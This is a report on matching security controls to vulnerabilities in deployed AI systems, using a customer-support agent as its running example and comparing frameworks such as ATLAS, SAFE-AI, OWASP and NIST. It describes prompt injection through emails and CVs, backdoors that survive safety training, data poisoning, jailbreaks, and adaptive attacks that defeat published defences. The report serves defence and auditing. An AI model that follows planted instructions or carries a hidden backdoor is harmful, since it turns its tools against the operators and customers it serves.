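# Matching defences to security vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems

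## What can be attacked in an AI system, and the kinds of defence

A control mapping is a table that links a computer system's security vulnerabilities to the measures meant to counter them. Security teams use these tables to decide what to build or buy, and auditors use them to look for known weaknesses that nobody has addressed. Control mapping is newer and harder for systems built on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system has the usual faults of software, but it also depends on a model whose behaviour comes from training on a very large body of data, not from instructions that programmers wrote line by line. Some of its weaknesses therefore cannot be traced to a faulty line of code that a programmer could correct.

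### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose a company has a customer support assistant built on an open-weight language model, which anyone can download, and runs the model on its own server. The assistant reads the company's help pages and customers' emails, and it can send email and issue small refunds. This setup is ordinary, and it has most of the parts that an attacker could attack.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Theft of the weights matters less for the support assistant than for a commercial developer, because the original weights are already public. It would matter more if the company trained the model further on its own correspondence.

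The company never sees the data used to train the model's weights. Developers collect much of it from the internet, and there is too much for any staff to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of the computing power used to train it.

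The inference server is the software that loads the model and answers requests. It relies on third-party software packages for jobs such as decoding images, and each package adds its own faults.

When a customer's email arrives, the model receives it together with other text. The input starts with the company's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by passages that a search program has fetched from the help pages (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation), and then the customer's message. The model receives all of this as a single run of text, with no separate channel for instructions.

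The remaining parts are the tools and the user interface. The tools are the programs the model uses to act, which for the support assistant are the mail program and the refund system. A model with tools is called an agent. The user interface is where people enter text and read the answers, and for the support assistant it is an ordinary inbox. Output can also be a hazard because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, other software may turn a model's answer into part of a web page, or into a command that runs without a human seeing it.

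The company controls only some of this. It can secure its server, edit its help pages and decide what the tools may do, but it had no say in the training data and cannot choose what strangers write to it. Running the model in-house does not remove all the risk. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) rates local models as "somewhat safer" but warns that they may still behave maliciously if an untrustworthy party trained them.

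### Vulnerability, control, pairing, residual risk

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use to cause harm. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions from different government publications. One of the narrowest covers only an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software", while others include weaknesses in procedures, design and internal controls. Under the narrow definition, an AI model that follows instructions planted in a customer's email might not count as vulnerable, because every line of code works as its programmer intended. The broad sense is more useful here because it covers such cases, as well as vulnerabilities in the defences themselves.

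A control is any measure meant to make an attack less likely or less damaging, whether or not it succeeds. Similarly, the glossary entry for NIST's *security control* describes a safeguard or countermeasure "designed to protect" a system's information. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a survey of published frameworks led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), instead defines a mitigation by its effect, as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". A filter that was designed to protect a system but stops no attacks is therefore a control under NIST's definition but not a mitigation under the MIT one.

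A pairing is the claim that one particular control reduces the risk from one particular vulnerability. For example, "Two-step login reduces the risk that someone steals the weights" is a pairing, and it may be true, false, or true only for some thieves. A control mapping is a table of pairings. It is usually many-to-many, with several controls for each vulnerability and several vulnerabilities for each control. Many of the 831 measures that Saeri and colleagues collected come with no statement of the risk they address, so there is no pairing to examine.

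Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place, and NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* in similar words. Risk depends on both the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does, and a control may reduce only one of them. If the company caps refunds at a small sum, a dishonest request is as likely to succeed as before, but the loss from each one is smaller. Somebody who can get one small refund may still be able to get a hundred.

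### Five groups of vulnerability

The first group consists of ordinary software flaws and tampered components. AI systems inherit the problems of the software supply chain, and Vassilev and colleagues list new kinds of dependency as well, such as third-party models and plugins. An attacker who takes over the inference server can reach the mailbox, and perhaps the refund system, without having to trick the model.

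Attackers can also steal weights or data. They can copy files, or send a model many carefully chosen queries and infer facts about its internals from the answers. The answers can also leak data, because models sometimes reproduce training text word for word and can repeat private material that an operator has included in their input. For the support assistant, the customers' correspondence is a more tempting target than the public weights.

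Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning, or by publishing an already corrupted model for others to download. A company that downloads such a model cannot count on its own later training to remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both further training by downstream users and additional safety training. Some researchers also use "poisoning" to describe altering the documents that a model looks up, but this is a different vulnerability because it changes what the model reads during use and leaves its weights unchanged.

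It therefore belongs with prompt injection and jailbreaks, the fourth group. In prompt injection, the model treats text from a third party, such as a web page or an email, as instructions. In a jailbreak, users get the model to do what its developer has forbidden. (NIST's taxonomy calls the third-party kind "indirect" prompt injection and also has a direct kind, in which the attacker is the user.) The distinction matters for defence because an operator can ban a user who attacks the system, but when the attack comes from a third party, the user is often the victim. The distinction is less clear for the support assistant, because a customer's email is both a request that it should answer and text from a stranger that it should not trust.

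The last weakness is an agent with too many permissions. Broad permissions do no harm by themselves, but they determine how much damage an attacker can do after finding some other way in. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the worst case for a model with tools as whatever could happen if the attacker had those tools directly. For the support assistant, that is whatever an attacker could do by sending email from the company and issuing refunds.

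Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) made a finer division for the research organisation RAND in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*. They examined generative AI systems component by component, from the training data and the splitting of text into tokens, through the layers of the model, to the user interfaces, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. They judge that most of these differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, because they arise from statistical learning, the make-up of the data or trade-offs in what the training optimises.

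They found that training data carries the greatest overall risk of any component, since a weakness that enters there persists and spreads to every deployment of the model. User-facing interfaces, including document retrieval, are the other major point of exposure. This ranking covers AI systems in general, and training data ranks higher on any such list because a single poisoned dataset can affect thousands of organisations. It would therefore be a mistake to copy the ranking directly into one company's table. The company with the support assistant has far more control over its inbox than over the training data, so it may reasonably start with the inbox.

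### What "partly patchable" means

Alhajjar and colleagues also concluded that many AI vulnerabilities are only partially patchable. Two cases side by side make the meaning clearer.

vLLM is a widely used inference server. According to the public record of one flaw in it, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an error message could disclose a detail of the server's memory, and an attacker could combine that with a second flaw to run code on the machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. A company that installs the new version has closed that hole, and anyone who doubts it can look up the version number. Other memory bugs may well turn up, but this one is finished.

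In an example from David C, someone sends a recruiter a CV with hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. This resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. No equivalent exists for current language models. A model predicts the next token from a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on.

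Developers can still make an attack less likely to succeed by training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, labelling outside text as outside text, or running a detector over the input. None of these measures creates the missing boundary, and a filter that blocks known phrases cannot cover the endless ways to reword a sentence. "Partly" here means that a fix can lower the rate of successful attacks but cannot end the class of attack.

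Vassilev and colleagues describe the mixing of data and instructions as similar to the flaw behind SQL injection, while David C calls the comparison dangerous. Both can be right, since the causes are much the same and the danger is in assuming that the fixes will be too. David C argues from how present models work and does not prove that a fix is impossible, so he says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. ekr similarly writes that nobody knows how to secure agents completely, and the NIST taxonomy advises designers to assume that an attack can succeed wherever a model is exposed to untrusted text.

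Poisoned data is hard to patch for another reason. A developer would first have to find it, which may be very difficult in a large dataset, and deleting it does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

So the operator cannot simply wait for an update. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended mitigation strategies beyond patching and said that warnings about vulnerabilities should inform and empower users and security managers as well as vendors. In a control mapping, installing an update for a memory flaw and installing a filter for prompt injection each take up one row. But the update leaves almost no risk from that particular flaw, while the risk left after installing the filter depends on how hard the attacker tries.

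### Four families of control

Saeri and colleagues sorted the measures in their survey into 23 subcategories, four of which cover most of the day-to-day work of defending a deployed system. The definitions below closely follow theirs.

| Family | What it consists of | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model and infrastructure security | Technical and physical safeguards that protect models, weights and infrastructure from unauthorised access, theft, tampering and espionage | Multi-factor login, physical access controls, tracking of weight files |
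| Testing and auditing | Systematic evaluations, by insiders or outsiders, that identify risks, verify safety and check performance against standards | Red teaming (testing by people or programs that play the attacker), outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Continuing observation of the system's behaviour, its users and its effects on society, to detect misuse, new dangerous capabilities and harm | Automated misuse detection, analysis of usage patterns |
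| Incident response and recovery | Procedures and technical systems that contain the harm from security incidents, safety failures or misuse, and restore safe operation | Emergency shutdown, return to an earlier version, drills |

The boundaries are a matter of convenience. The MIT scheme, for instance, puts filters on a model's input and output under a separate heading, "model safety engineering", and the curation of training data under "data governance". A table for the support assistant would need both.

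### Preventing, detecting and responding

A second way to sort controls is by when they take effect. NIST (2024) organised version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that explicitly extends to AI systems, around six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Protect covers safeguards that make an attack less likely or less harmful. Detect means finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond means containing an incident, and Recover means getting back to normal. NIST has since started to adapt the framework to AI. Its preliminary draft profile of December 2025 lists securing AI system components as the first of three focus areas.

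Infrastructure security mostly protects, monitoring detects, and incident response covers the last two functions. Testing fits best under Identify, the function concerned with understanding one's risks, because it shows where an attack would succeed but doesn't stop it. The risk falls only if the people who run the system then change something. Monitoring similarly helps only if someone reads the alerts. Matching prompt injection with red teaming therefore leaves a second step unstated, which is to act on the results, and whoever fills in the table should know who will carry it out.

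The value of detection and response also depends on whether the harm can be undone. Suppose an email tricks the support assistant into forwarding one customer's correspondence to a stranger. A preventive control would be a mail tool that can reply only to the sender's address. A detective control would alert staff to messages going to unfamiliar addresses, and staff could respond by switching off the mail tool and warning the customer. By then the stranger would have the correspondence, and the company could not get it back. If the assistant instead issues a fraudulent refund, the company may be able to reverse it, and otherwise loses only a small sum, so noticing the fraud the next morning is nearly as good as preventing it.

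## How published frameworks link vulnerabilities to controls

The company that runs the support assistant could draw up a rough control mapping in an afternoon. It would list its vulnerabilities down the side of a sheet and its controls across the top, and decide for each cell whether that control does anything about that vulnerability. With one vulnerability from each of the five groups and four controls, the sheet might look like this:

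| Vulnerability | Install updates promptly | Restrict the mail tool and cap refunds | Filter incoming text | Log activity and review the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flaw in the inference server | Yes | | | Yes |
| Theft of customers' correspondence | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Backdoor in the downloaded model | | Yes | | Yes |
| Prompt injection in a customer's email | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent with too many permissions | | Yes | | Yes |

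The table is many-to-many because an attack takes several steps and the company can interrupt it at more than one. Instructions hidden in an email succeed only if they get past the filter, the model follows them, and a tool carries them out. The same control also appears in several rows because different attacks pass through the same parts of the system. An attacker who wants the assistant to send out correspondence needs the mail tool, whether the attack began with an email or with a backdoor in the model, so restricting that tool to replying only to the sender makes both attacks harder.

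An update that removes a flaw gets the same "Yes" as a cap that only limits the loss. Log review has a "Yes" in all five rows, so ranking the controls by number of marks would put it first, although it prevents nothing by itself.

The company also had to choose how finely to divide the rows. It could have split prompt injection into separate rows for emails, help pages and attachments, and each would have needed its own answers. Published frameworks differ widely on this. One well-known list has ten entries, Alhajjar and colleagues list 31 classes of vulnerability, and MITRE's largest catalogue for AI has 101 techniques. A framework with 40 threats and 100 controls has 4,000 cells, far too many to test one by one, so experts fill most of them by judgement.

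Choosing controls also depends on work that the grid does not show. The OWASP AI Exchange is a free guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The copy hosted by EXIN, a certification body, lists selecting controls as the seventh of ten steps. Earlier steps include estimating likelihood and impact and deciding who is responsible for what. The next step is accepting the residual risk.

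### What a filled cell means

The published frameworks rest on much the same grid, but a filled cell does not mean the same thing in all of them.

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, kept by MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation. It groups techniques (the methods attackers use) under tactics (the attackers' goals), and links techniques to mitigations. The May 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 57 case studies in the same release. ATLAS has far fewer mitigations than techniques. In September 2025 it had 26 mitigations and 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 32 mitigations for that November. The catalogue also changes fast, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes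 a move to monthly releases. A company that copied the list of techniques in September 2025 would have lacked about a third of those in the May 2026 release.

Since September 2025, each technique has carried a maturity grade. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. CyberDefenders describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's red team queried an internal model until they could build a working copy, then used the copy to find inputs that the original mishandled. That exercise would support a grade of "demonstrated" under MITRE's definitions.

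PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, shows prompt injection as "realized" and lists mitigations below. The grade means only that the attack is real, and does not apply to the mitigations. The reasons given for the mitigations can be thin. One mitigation consists of written guidelines telling a model how to behave, and PromptRiskDB links it to at least seven techniques. For five of them, including jailbreaks and data leakage, it gives the same reason, that guidelines "can instruct the model to refuse a response to unsafe inputs". That is true, since an operator can write any instruction, but it does not show whether the model will obey under attack. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposed checking this with automated tests while developers are still building the system.

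OWASP's Top 10 lists are shorter and closer to plain advice. One covers applications built on large language models and another covers agents. Each entry describes a risk and recommends ways to prevent it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) notes that prompt injection ranks first among the risks for generative AI. Because the lists rank risks rather than controls, the controls recommended for the top entry may work rather badly.

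Other frameworks start from controls that organisations already have. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies generally use. It was not originally written or adopted with AI in mind. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), selects 100 of its controls and matches them to 40 threats. It divides an AI system into its environment, platform, model and data, and lists controls separately for each part. It also describes each threat in prose and adds a column on residual risk.

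In SAFE-AI, a filled cell means that experts consider a control especially relevant to one threat in one part of the system. Least privilege, the rule that people and programs should have only the access they need, appears against ten of the 40 threats. A control may still be relevant where a cell is empty. For example, the row for model poisoning lists only one control, which concerns suppliers, but the accompanying text also recommends controlling access to models and testing them continually. A company that copied only the control codes into its own spreadsheet would miss that advice.

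A grid of plain ticks would also lose the residual-risk column, which describes the remaining risk in words rather than numbers and separates pairings that would otherwise look alike. For attacks on the power supply, Kressel and colleagues expect "little residual risk" if the operator plans properly. For prompt injection, they write that there is "a limit to how effective the controls can be", because the text can come from any source the operator does not control.

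NIST is adapting the same catalogue through overlays, each a selection of controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay's makers can modify controls, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and became COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Documents issued earlier keep the old name.

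Most of the overlays do not exist yet. The project covers five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. On the date of the renaming, the newest item listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to finish the series in 2027. The support assistant is both a generative system and an agent, so neither overlay it needs is available.

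In the outline, NIST maps the attacks in its own taxonomy to controls, identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and then adapts the selection to a particular use. Each entry has a space for the codes of the relevant attacks, the stages of the AI life cycle and the assumptions behind the entry. The entry on least privilege, for example, extends the rule from staff to software services and AI agents, and suggests giving each its own identity instead of a shared account.

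NIST assumes that the user already has its standard controls for moderate-impact systems in place, so an overlay may include an enhancement without the basic control it builds on. This is sensible for a federal agency, but a small company that adopted only the overlay would get the enhancements without the basic controls. The attack codes may also need revision, because NIST (2026) announced a new draft of the taxonomy on 9 November, this time focused on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

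The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, starts with controls instead of threats. It lists 243 control objectives, each stating what an organisation should achieve, and marks the categories of threat each one is relevant to. It also marks who should do the work, such as the model's provider, the application's provider or the customer. This helps the company with the support assistant, because the company is responsible for the assistant's mail tool but not for the training data. A mark against "data poisoning" shows that the objective is relevant to that threat, but not how much poisoning the control would stop.

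RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) includes a questionnaire and offers advice on controls that depends on the user's answers about the system. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* gives each control a code and a sentence on the risks it reduces. For example, backup storage that nobody can alter is meant to lower the risk of unauthorised changes that could lead to poisoning or misconfiguration. The sentence does not give the size of the reduction.

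To rank controls, RAND used a weighted sum. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes adding up weighted threats, taken from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), to find the controls that "potentially reduce risk the most". In general, the score of a control in such a sum is

score = Σ (weight of each threat × entry in the control's cell for that threat).

The result depends heavily on what the cells hold. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company gives its five vulnerabilities weights of 3, 4, 1, 5 and 3, in the order of the table above, and counts each "Yes" as 1. Reviewing logs scores 16, restricting the tools 13, installing updates 7 and filtering text 5. If the company instead replaces each "Yes" with a guess at the share of the risk that the control removes, and guesses a tenth for reviewing logs and a half for restricting the tools, reviewing logs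 falls to 1.6 and restricting the tools leads with 6.5. The order of these two controls reverses even though the same cells are filled.

### Linking one framework to another

An organisation that answers to several customers or regulators soon has several of these tables. Using more than one framework may help, since the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the risks. Cisco was introducing its own framework, however, so it had a reason to stress the gaps. To avoid repeating work for each framework, organisations use crosswalks, which link the controls of one framework to those of another.

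The simplest crosswalk records only that two controls are related. NIST's Interagency Report 8477, a 2024 guide to making such links, describes this style along with more exact ones. One of these uses terms from set theory and has five possible relationships. The examples here use imaginary controls, A from one framework and B from another.

| Relationship | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
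| A is a subset of B | B contains everything in A and more | A: two-step login for administrators. B: two-step login for all staff |
| A is a superset of B | A contains everything in B and more | A: log every action by the assistant. B: log every refund |
| A intersects with B | They overlap, and each contains something that the other lacks | A: scan all incoming email. B: scan all text that reaches the model |
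| A is equal to B | Both require the same thing, perhaps in different words | A: keep a tested backup. B: maintain a backup and test it |
| No relationship | They share nothing | A: emergency power for the server room. B: human approval of refunds |

The direction of a relationship between controls matters. A company that requires two-step login for all staff also meets the requirement for administrators, but requiring it only for administrators does not meet the wider requirement. When two controls are related by "intersects with", meeting either one leaves part of the other unmet. In the example, scanning email does not catch instructions on a help page, which reach the model by another route. An auditor cannot tell these cases apart if the crosswalk records only that two controls are linked.

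The guide also asks mappers to state whether they compared the controls' wording, meaning or results. Two controls may use nearly the same words but require different work, particularly when one of them predates language models. For example, "input validation" on a refund form can mean checking that the amount is a number below the cap. An email may contain any sentence, so no similar rule separates valid emails from invalid ones.

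A crosswalk also links controls only to other controls, not to attacks. If the original framework pairs an attack with the wrong control, even an accurate crosswalk carries the mistake into the next framework. Researchers have also found errors in crosswalks themselves.

### How many published controls name a risk

Many published lists of controls do not map those controls to risks. Saeri and colleagues collected 831 measures from 13 documents and recorded whether each document connected its measures to risks. Seven did so explicitly, two implicitly and four not at all. One document with explicit links pairs a system for validating an AI's alignment with the risk that the AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Where the link is implicit, the risk appears only in the description of the measure, as in "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities".

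The four documents without links are mostly short. Summing Saeri and colleagues' counts for each document gives 71 of the 831 measures from these four, 221 from documents with implicit links, and 539, almost two thirds, from documents that make some explicit link. These labels apply to whole documents, so a measure from the last group does not necessarily have a pairing.

The four families of control from the previous section account for 239 of the measures, or 29 per cent:

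| Family | Measures | Documents that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 of 13 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 of 13 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 of 13 |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 9 of 13 |

Testing has four times as many measures as infrastructure security, although almost the same number of documents mention each. These counts don't measure importance or how common the measures are in practice, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them that way. Part of the gap may come from how finely authors divide each subject. A document can list a dozen kinds of evaluation separately and cover all of network security in one line.

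The researchers picked widely discussed documents, mostly about developers of the most capable models, and did not search systematically. They also left out measures for particular sectors. The needs of a company that downloads a model and connects it to a mailbox are therefore probably underrepresented.

The researchers tried using language models to compile the database, but did it by hand because the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures. Sixteen measures, including "avoiding hype", fitted none of the categories. They did not evaluate whether any measure works, what it costs or how it interacts with others. Interactions are important in a many-to-many table because several controls in the same row may fail for the same reason.

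### Prompt injection in three frameworks

Suppose the company looks up prompt injection in ATLAS, SAFE-AI and OWASP's list for language model applications, and copies out the controls.

| Framework | Controls against prompt injection |
|---|---|
| ATLAS | Include guardrails around the model, guidelines for its behaviour, and logging of what people submit to it |
| SAFE-AI, row for "indirect" prompt injection | Least privilege, review of audit records, limits on who can make changes, protection against malicious code, system monitoring, input validation |
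| OWASP Top 10 for language model applications, 2025 edition | Constrain the model's behaviour, define and check output formats, filter input and output, least privilege, human approval for high-risk actions, keep outside content separate and labelled, adversarial testing |

ATLAS includes guardrails, SAFE-AI includes input validation and OWASP's list includes filtering, all of which check the text itself. A company that looked for agreement between the frameworks would therefore start with a filter, even though their recommendations are not tests of whether filters work. The frameworks may agree only because filtering is an obvious thing to suggest.

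OWASP lists human approval as a control for prompt injection, but SAFE-AI does not. SAFE-AI recommends it in the prose for a different threat, "excessive agency", which is its term for an agent with too many permissions. This makes sense in theory, because approval limits what an agent can do but doesn't make the model harder to trick. However, a reader who looks up only prompt injection in SAFE-AI will miss the recommendation.

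SAFE-AI's treatment of least privilege causes a similar problem. The framework, by Kressel and colleagues, has one row for prompt injection through text from the user ("direct") and another for text from a third party ("indirect"), and it lists least privilege only in the second. The support assistant's emails fit both rows, since a customer is both a user and a third party. If the company classifies a malicious email as direct injection, the listed controls are access enforcement, malicious code protection, monitoring and input validation. Classifying the same email as indirect replaces access enforcement with least privilege, which is the reason to restrict the mail tool. The OWASP entry avoids this problem by covering both kinds together.

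NIST's overlays cannot yet resolve this question. In the predictive AI outline, the entry on detecting unauthorised commands recommends that software check incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for commands with a fixed form, but it would work badly for the support assistant because a language model has no fixed boundary between commands and data, as David C explained in his warning about the comparison with SQL injection. One of the outline's two uses is screening job applicants' CVs, so a company might well be tempted to reuse the entry when it replaces an older classifier with a language model.

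Together, the three lists give the company a decent set of defences to consider. It could restrict the mail tool, require approval for unusual refunds, label the customer's text as outside content, filter that text and keep logs. None of the lists shows how much each measure would lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Who relies on these tables

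Security staff use published mappings between vulnerabilities and controls to decide what to build. The US Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide, for example, directs cybersecurity professionals and wider AI teams to a set of mapping tables as they move through a system's life cycle. These users may not have time to examine the reasoning behind each row, and often they don't have access to it.

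Assessors use these frameworks to decide what to ask. Kressel and colleagues supply interview questions for each control and the answers an assessor should expect, so an assessor can turn a pairing in the table into a pass-or-fail question for an organisation. Saeri and colleagues expect their categories to help auditors break a broad review into specific parts and to help regulators turn general duties, such as "implement appropriate risk controls", into measurable criteria.

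Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments made with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start before then will have to choose for themselves what to check. The published control mappings are an obvious place to look.

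## What counts as evidence that a control works

To choose between a filter and a restricted mail tool, the company needs to know how much each would reduce the risk. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, attributes uncertainty about safeguards to a shortage of common metrics for how they perform in real use. The company therefore has to rely on several kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

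### Expert opinion

The published tables rest on expert judgements, usually with no record of who made them or how sure they were. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is more transparent. It surveyed 76 experts, out of 303 invited, about 27 measures and four society-wide risks. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that each of three measures would be effective against all four risks: sharing reports of incidents and security information, independent audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release.

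The experts surveyed were told to assume that each measure was well executed. That makes their answers easier to compare, but it leaves out a large part of the problem, since a company that pays for an audit cannot be sure of getting a good one. Three quarters of the people invited did not answer, and the survey covered far broader risks than a hijacked mailbox.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a later survey that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of others. In early 2025, 24 US experts judged whether 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were desirable and feasible, and they put mandatory audits among the least promising. This does not necessarily contradict Uuk and colleagues, because audits can work well even if a law requiring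 them has no chance of passing.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Delphi study, asked 272 experts to estimate harm over five years with and without "pragmatic mitigations", which MIT Sloan describes as cost-effective, reasonable interventions. Without the mitigations, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent with the mitigations in place. The experts assessed the mitigations together, so the difference cannot show that any one defence works against a particular vulnerability. The researchers also describe their figures as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

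Researchers can seldom check such beliefs against results. In one exception, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology. The subject was biology, so security experts might do better, but expertise in a field evidently does not guarantee accurate predictions about experiments in it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, says that few people know both AI development and the fields in which the harm would occur.

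Expert opinion is most useful for deciding what to test first, and for rare disasters that nobody can test. The company should treat a pairing as a hypothesis if expert opinion is the only support for it.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

In a static test, the tester runs a fixed set of known attacks and counts how many succeed, ideally both with and without the control. These tests take little effort, can be repeated, and allow a fair comparison between two versions of a system. A bad result is informative because an attacker could use the same attacks, but a good result is harder to interpret.

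*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, shows that tests using only known attacks can understate a model's vulnerability to new ones. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent works with simulated email, banking and similar tools. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and hides a malicious instruction in the material it has to read. Against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest known attack succeeded in only 11 per cent of scenarios. Red teamers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on the others, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

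Both tests used the same model. Neither figure describes a current product, but a static test of a current product has the same limitation. Other researchers have since defeated 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defence.

In adaptive testing, a successful attack proves that the control can fail, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these testers did not find a way through with the skill, time and access they had. Testers tend to find more successful attacks when they put in more effort. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. A small team testing for a week might have found no successful attack on several of those models.

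### What a low success rate means over many tries

Suppose the company's filter stops 99 of every 100 malicious emails. If p is the chance that one try succeeds, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attacker can send k = 100 emails for almost nothing. If each one succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

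The filter may also have a perfect record so far. Medical researchers often face the same situation when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect, and they use what they call the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces in the medical literature to 1975. If n independent tests produce no successes, the upper 95 per cent bound on the true rate is about

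3 / n.

The 3 comes from finding the failure rate p at which all n tests would pass only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a small p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has the 63 per cent chance calculated above of getting at least one past the filter.

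*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for samples larger than 30, also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The company should check its own tests the same way. If the tester checks only whether the assistant sent an email, a test in which it issued a fraudulent refund will be counted as harmless.

Both formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success and that one try has no effect on the next. Real attacks break these assumptions, so the formulas can predict a success rate that is too high or too low. When CAISI repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one try to 80 per cent with 25. The first formula, with p = 0.57, predicts practically 100 per cent. The difference is probably because some tasks succeeded nearly every time and others hardly ever did, and repetition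 adds little to either.

The formula is instead too optimistic when the attacker learns from failed attempts. In an invented example, the first email has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each failure raises the next email's chance by one percentage point. The chance of at least one success in 20 tries is then about 90 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for an attacker who learns nothing. Because the support assistant's model is public, an attacker could do much of this learning on a private copy, and the company would see only the last email.

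The rule of three has a related problem. It assumes that the tests resemble what the system will later face, just as patients in a trial are meant to resemble the people who will later take the drug. Attackers undermine that assumption because they look for whatever the testers missed. Running 30,000 tests without a failure, instead of 300, would lower the bound to 0.01 per cent, but only for attacks like those in the test set. Multiplying the failure rates of two filters is a similar mistake if one trick gets past both.

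### Breaches and insurance claims

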